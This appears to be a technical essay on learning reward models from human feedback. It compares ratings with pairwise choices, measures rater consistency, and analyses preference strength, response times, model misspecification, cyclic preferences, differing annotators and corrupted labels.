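Choosing the better translation improved agreement very little. The only large gain came from marking errors in two translations side by side, which produces a numerical score for each. This suggests that seeing both options helps more than giving a relative answer. But choosing was about a third cheaper than marking errors in one translation at a time. The researchers picked pairs of systems of similar quality, so low agreement is unsurprising. They also collected the one-at-a-time labels a year before the others.

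Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested side-by-side scoring. Professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100, seeing one to four at a time. With three on screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average disagreement between two raters fell from 20 to 17 points. But when raters scored the same translation twice, their scores differed by an average of 10.5 points with three on screen and 9.7 with one, so they were no more consistent with themselves.

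All ten translation systems also scored between 5 and 11 points higher when raters saw translations in pairs rather than one at a time. CommandA-MT scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 in both formats, but its average of 76.5 in the single format is below DeepSeek-V3's 80.7 in the paired format. A learner that pooled scores from the two formats could therefore rank the systems wrongly. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't use a rating scale.

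People also use rating scales differently. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Rankings from pairwise choices correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for rankings from scores. If the same person scores both actions, subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of a strict rater's low average, but not the effect of how much of the scale that rater uses. Pairwise choices also varied by rater, with some people never declaring a tie and others declaring one in a quarter of comparisons.

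Comparing items doesn't reliably take less time than rating them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing than at rating, although they agreed more when comparing. Rating a caption took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading, and comparing two long responses requires reading both.

### Do people agree with themselves?

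Disagreement between raters reflects both noise and real differences of opinion. Asking the same person twice isolates the noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot responses without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two independent answers about the same pair agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability of choosing the response with the higher reward. If every pair had the same reward difference, 68% agreement would mean p = 0.8, or a difference of about 1.4. This conversion is rough because real differences vary, people may remember their answers, and these participants could also say that the responses were about the same. Still, it suggests that people's choices are closer to the noisy choices of the Bradley-Terry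 model than to those of the error-free teacher in the robot experiments.

There is no equally clear figure for how often people's scores are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, in which the same rater gave identical exchanges scores that differed by 15 to 90 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

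The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often people rate the same request differently when it is reworded. It contains harm ratings from 100 people, including ratings of pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

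Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters' errors don't average out, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Part of this difference may arise because a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. Both datasets contain ratings, so the study doesn't establish that the same people would have been more consistent if they had compared responses instead.

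### Asking how strong the preference is

A comparison can also record how much better the winner is. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually train on relative judgments, but they often collect them on scales with five or eight levels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

These levels contain some information. In the repeated comparisons above, people chose the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if slightly better. The same conversion gives reward differences of about 1.7 and 0.9. With only 75 comparisons, the gap between the two percentages could easily be due to chance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on the "much better" pairs. That is sensible for a test, but fitting reward weights only to those pairs would exaggerate the weights, because it would leave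 out many of the close comparisons.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, five labelers labeled more than 25,000 pairs of responses by stating how much they would pay to replace one with the other. They said that each label took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. With a linear reward, the learner can regress these amounts on the feature differences. As with scores, this removes the factor of 1/γ, but any distortion in the amounts carries over to the estimated weights.

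Models trained on the amounts people stated did better on chat benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, than models trained on choices. They also predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained only on choices can't learn the unit in which people state amounts.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers supplied four labels for each pair of responses. The method ranks the comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to reproduce both that ranking and the choices. Ranking by the strength that labelers stated improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points. Ranking by how many of the four labelers agreed improved it by 3.0 points.

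Measuring agreement takes four labels per pair. A linear estimator that keeps all four already uses this information, because a pair with a 4–0 split and one with a 2–2 split contribute different win rates to the likelihood. The developer loses it only by reducing the four labels to a majority vote.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and timing them takes no extra effort. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines times with a linear reward through a model from psychology. A person accumulates evidence at an average rate u, which is proportional to the reward difference, with random fluctuations. They choose the first option if the evidence reaches a level a, and the second if it reaches −a. This leads to

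P(choose the first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a/u) · tanh(au)

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward difference of 2au. If we code the choice as 1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time is exactly u/a. The learner can therefore compute this ratio for each logged pair and regress it on the feature differences using ordinary linear regression.

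The next table shows the most that the times could add. It gives the large-sample variance of an estimated reward difference after n comparisons, calculated from the model's likelihood with a = 1.

| Gap | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/n | 4/n |
| 1 | 5.1/n | 4.3/n |
| 3 | 22/n | 6.6/n |
| 5 | 150/n | 10/n |

Response times help most when one option is much better than the other. In the earlier case, where A's reward exceeds B's by 5.0 and C's exceeds B's by 4.8, the learner would need about 2,000 comparisons of each action with B instead of 27,000.

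The gain depends on separating decision time from the time people spend reading. The model treats each person's reading time as known and the same for every pair. This is reasonable for a choice between two snacks but not for responses of different lengths. Like RL-LOW, the regression needs repeated labels for each pair. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, adding times helped the learner find the best option more often. Kaufmann and colleagues found no useful signal in the times from MultiPref, even when they compared each labeler's times only with that labeler's other times. They suggest that the extra questions in that dataset, such as written justifications, obscured any signal.

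### What the estimate converges to when the model is wrong

Better labels still leave the question of whether people choose as the linear Bradley-Terry model assumes. If they don't, maximum likelihood converges to the weights θ that satisfy

E[ (p − σ(⟨θ, δ⟩)) · δ ] = 0

where p is the actual probability that the first action wins and the average is over the pairs in the log. The fitted model matches the actual win rates on average, weighted by each feature difference, but can be wrong about every individual pair. Because the average is over the log, two developers who study the same people but log different pairs can get different weights.

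The Bradley-Terry model describes the noise in repeated choices between the same two responses, so testing its logistic curve directly requires many labels on the same pair, which few datasets have. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* tests the curve indirectly. It reports that the amounts people would pay had a more peaked distribution than the logistic, with thinner tails, and presents this as evidence against the model. But the model doesn't restrict how reward differences vary from pair to pair, so a dataset full of close pairs would look peaked even if the model were exactly right.

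Inattention is a more concrete reason to expect a different curve. Suppose labelers guess at random 20% of the time and otherwise follow the model. No action can then win more than 90% of its comparisons, which shrinks large estimated differences more than small ones. In the three-action example, A still ranks above C. But consider a log that compares two actions with a zero-reward alternative:

| Action | Features | True reward | Estimate with unlimited labels |
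|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 3.3 | 1.91 |
| Y | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| Z (not in the log) | (0, 2) | 3.0 | 2.24 |

The greedy policy picks Z and loses 0.3, however long the log becomes. Pessimism doesn't help, for the same reason as with a nonlinear reward. Adding the guessing rate to the model fixes this but makes the loss non-convex. The rate also can't be estimated from a log of close pairs, because guessing and small reward gaps both push win rates towards one half. Including some pairs with an obvious answer would solve that problem. Even when the rate is known, if raters guess 20% of the time, close pairs need about 56% more labels for the same precision.

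### When preferences go in circles

The Bradley-Terry model also rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong et al., 2024) cites psychological evidence that individuals sometimes have such preferences, and notes that pooling different people's choices makes cycles more likely. Its experiments don't test this on people.

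Suppose action A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and each action has its own feature. If the log contains equal numbers of all three comparisons, the estimated rewards are all equal. If it contains 450 comparisons of A with B, 450 of B with C and 100 of C with A, A gets the highest estimated reward, 0.89 above C's, even though C usually beats A. If a different pair is the rare one, a different action comes out best. The policy therefore depends on how often the developer chose each pair, and adding more labels in the same proportions doesn't change it.

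Ye and colleagues replace the reward with a general preference function, P(s, a, a′), which gives the probability that a beats a′ and may contain cycles. The goal becomes a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, apart from a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the example, with a weak penalty, that policy picks each action a third of the time. For a fixed log, their algorithm keeps every preference function that fits the labels and finds the policy with the best worst-case result against any rival under any of those functions. With probability at least 1 − η, the shortfall is at most

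4√( 2 log(|𝒫|/η) · C/n )

where |𝒫| is the number of candidate functions and C measures coverage. The bound has no exponential factor in the reward range, since it concerns win probabilities instead of rewards.

The drawback is that C requires the log to cover the target policy against every rival. In the original three-action log, a linear reward model can rank action A against action C through B, but an unrestricted preference function can't. With 100 actions, an unrestricted function has 4,950 pairs to learn, while 99 well-chosen pairs are enough to connect all the actions under the Bradley-Terry model. Ye and colleagues expect C to be enormous for language models and conclude that a fixed log is unlikely to be enough to learn the best policy, so they turn to collecting new comparisons.

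They also present two pieces of weak evidence that the Bradley-Terry model fits badly. First, reward models predict only about 70% of human choices. But if the typical gap in reward between two answers were just under 1, even a perfect model would do no better, because the remaining choices would be noise. Second, a preference model built on LLaMA3-8B scored 95% on a test of reasoning, while a reward model trained on the same data scored 88%. The differences on other tests were much smaller. The preference model takes both answers as input and can compare them directly, which would help even if preferences had no cycles.

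### When people have different weights

The assumption that everyone shares one vector θ* is the most likely to fail. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one labeler and emotionally supportive to another. Each labeler can be perfectly consistent, so asking them the same questions again wouldn't reveal the difference.

The pooled estimate matches the average choice probabilities and can differ from the average of people's rewards. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A to C by 2, and 40% prefer C to A by 5. A wins 53% of the comparisons, so the estimated reward is 0.12 higher for A, although the average reward is 0.8 higher for C. A strong preference counts for hardly more than a moderate one because even a person who always picks C makes only one choice per comparison.

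Estimating separate weights for each annotator avoids this mixture, but each estimate then uses only that annotator's part of the log. With 227 equally active annotators, the standard errors would be about 15 times as large as for a shared vector. A compromise is to share most of the weights and let only a few vary by person. Someone must still decide how to combine the rewards into one policy, which requires assuming that a difference of 1 means the same to everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models with annotator-specific parameters can absorb much of the variation, but object that such models treat an answer from a person with no opinion as an unusual preference. Ji and colleagues leave the comparison of ratings and preferences from a mixed group of annotators as an open problem.

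### Corrupted labels

A few careless or dishonest labelers can do disproportionate damage when some actions appear in few of the logged comparisons. In the three-action example, C truly beats B 69% of the time and A beats B 73% of the time. If someone who always picks C supplied 13% of the comparisons between C and B, C's win rate in the log would also reach 73%, and any larger share would make C look better than A. Because so few entries involve C, that labeler's comparisons would make up only 1.3% of the log.

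If the log doesn't record who gave which label, no estimator can undo this, because an uncorrupted log would look exactly the same if C really were slightly better than A. A method that tolerates a given share of corrupted labels must allow for both possibilities, so its guarantee includes a loss that doesn't shrink as the log grows. The allowance must be largest for rarely logged actions, because a few labels can move their estimates the most.

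Recording which annotator made each judgment makes screening possible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies a check in which an annotator labels the same pair twice, with no expert grading. It finds that this often detects poor work better than comparing annotators with an expert, especially on datasets where preferences are close to evenly split, because an honest annotator may disagree with the expert on such pairs. The check requires a second label for every pair it covers, and it misses anyone who is consistently wrong, including a labeler who always gives the same answer.
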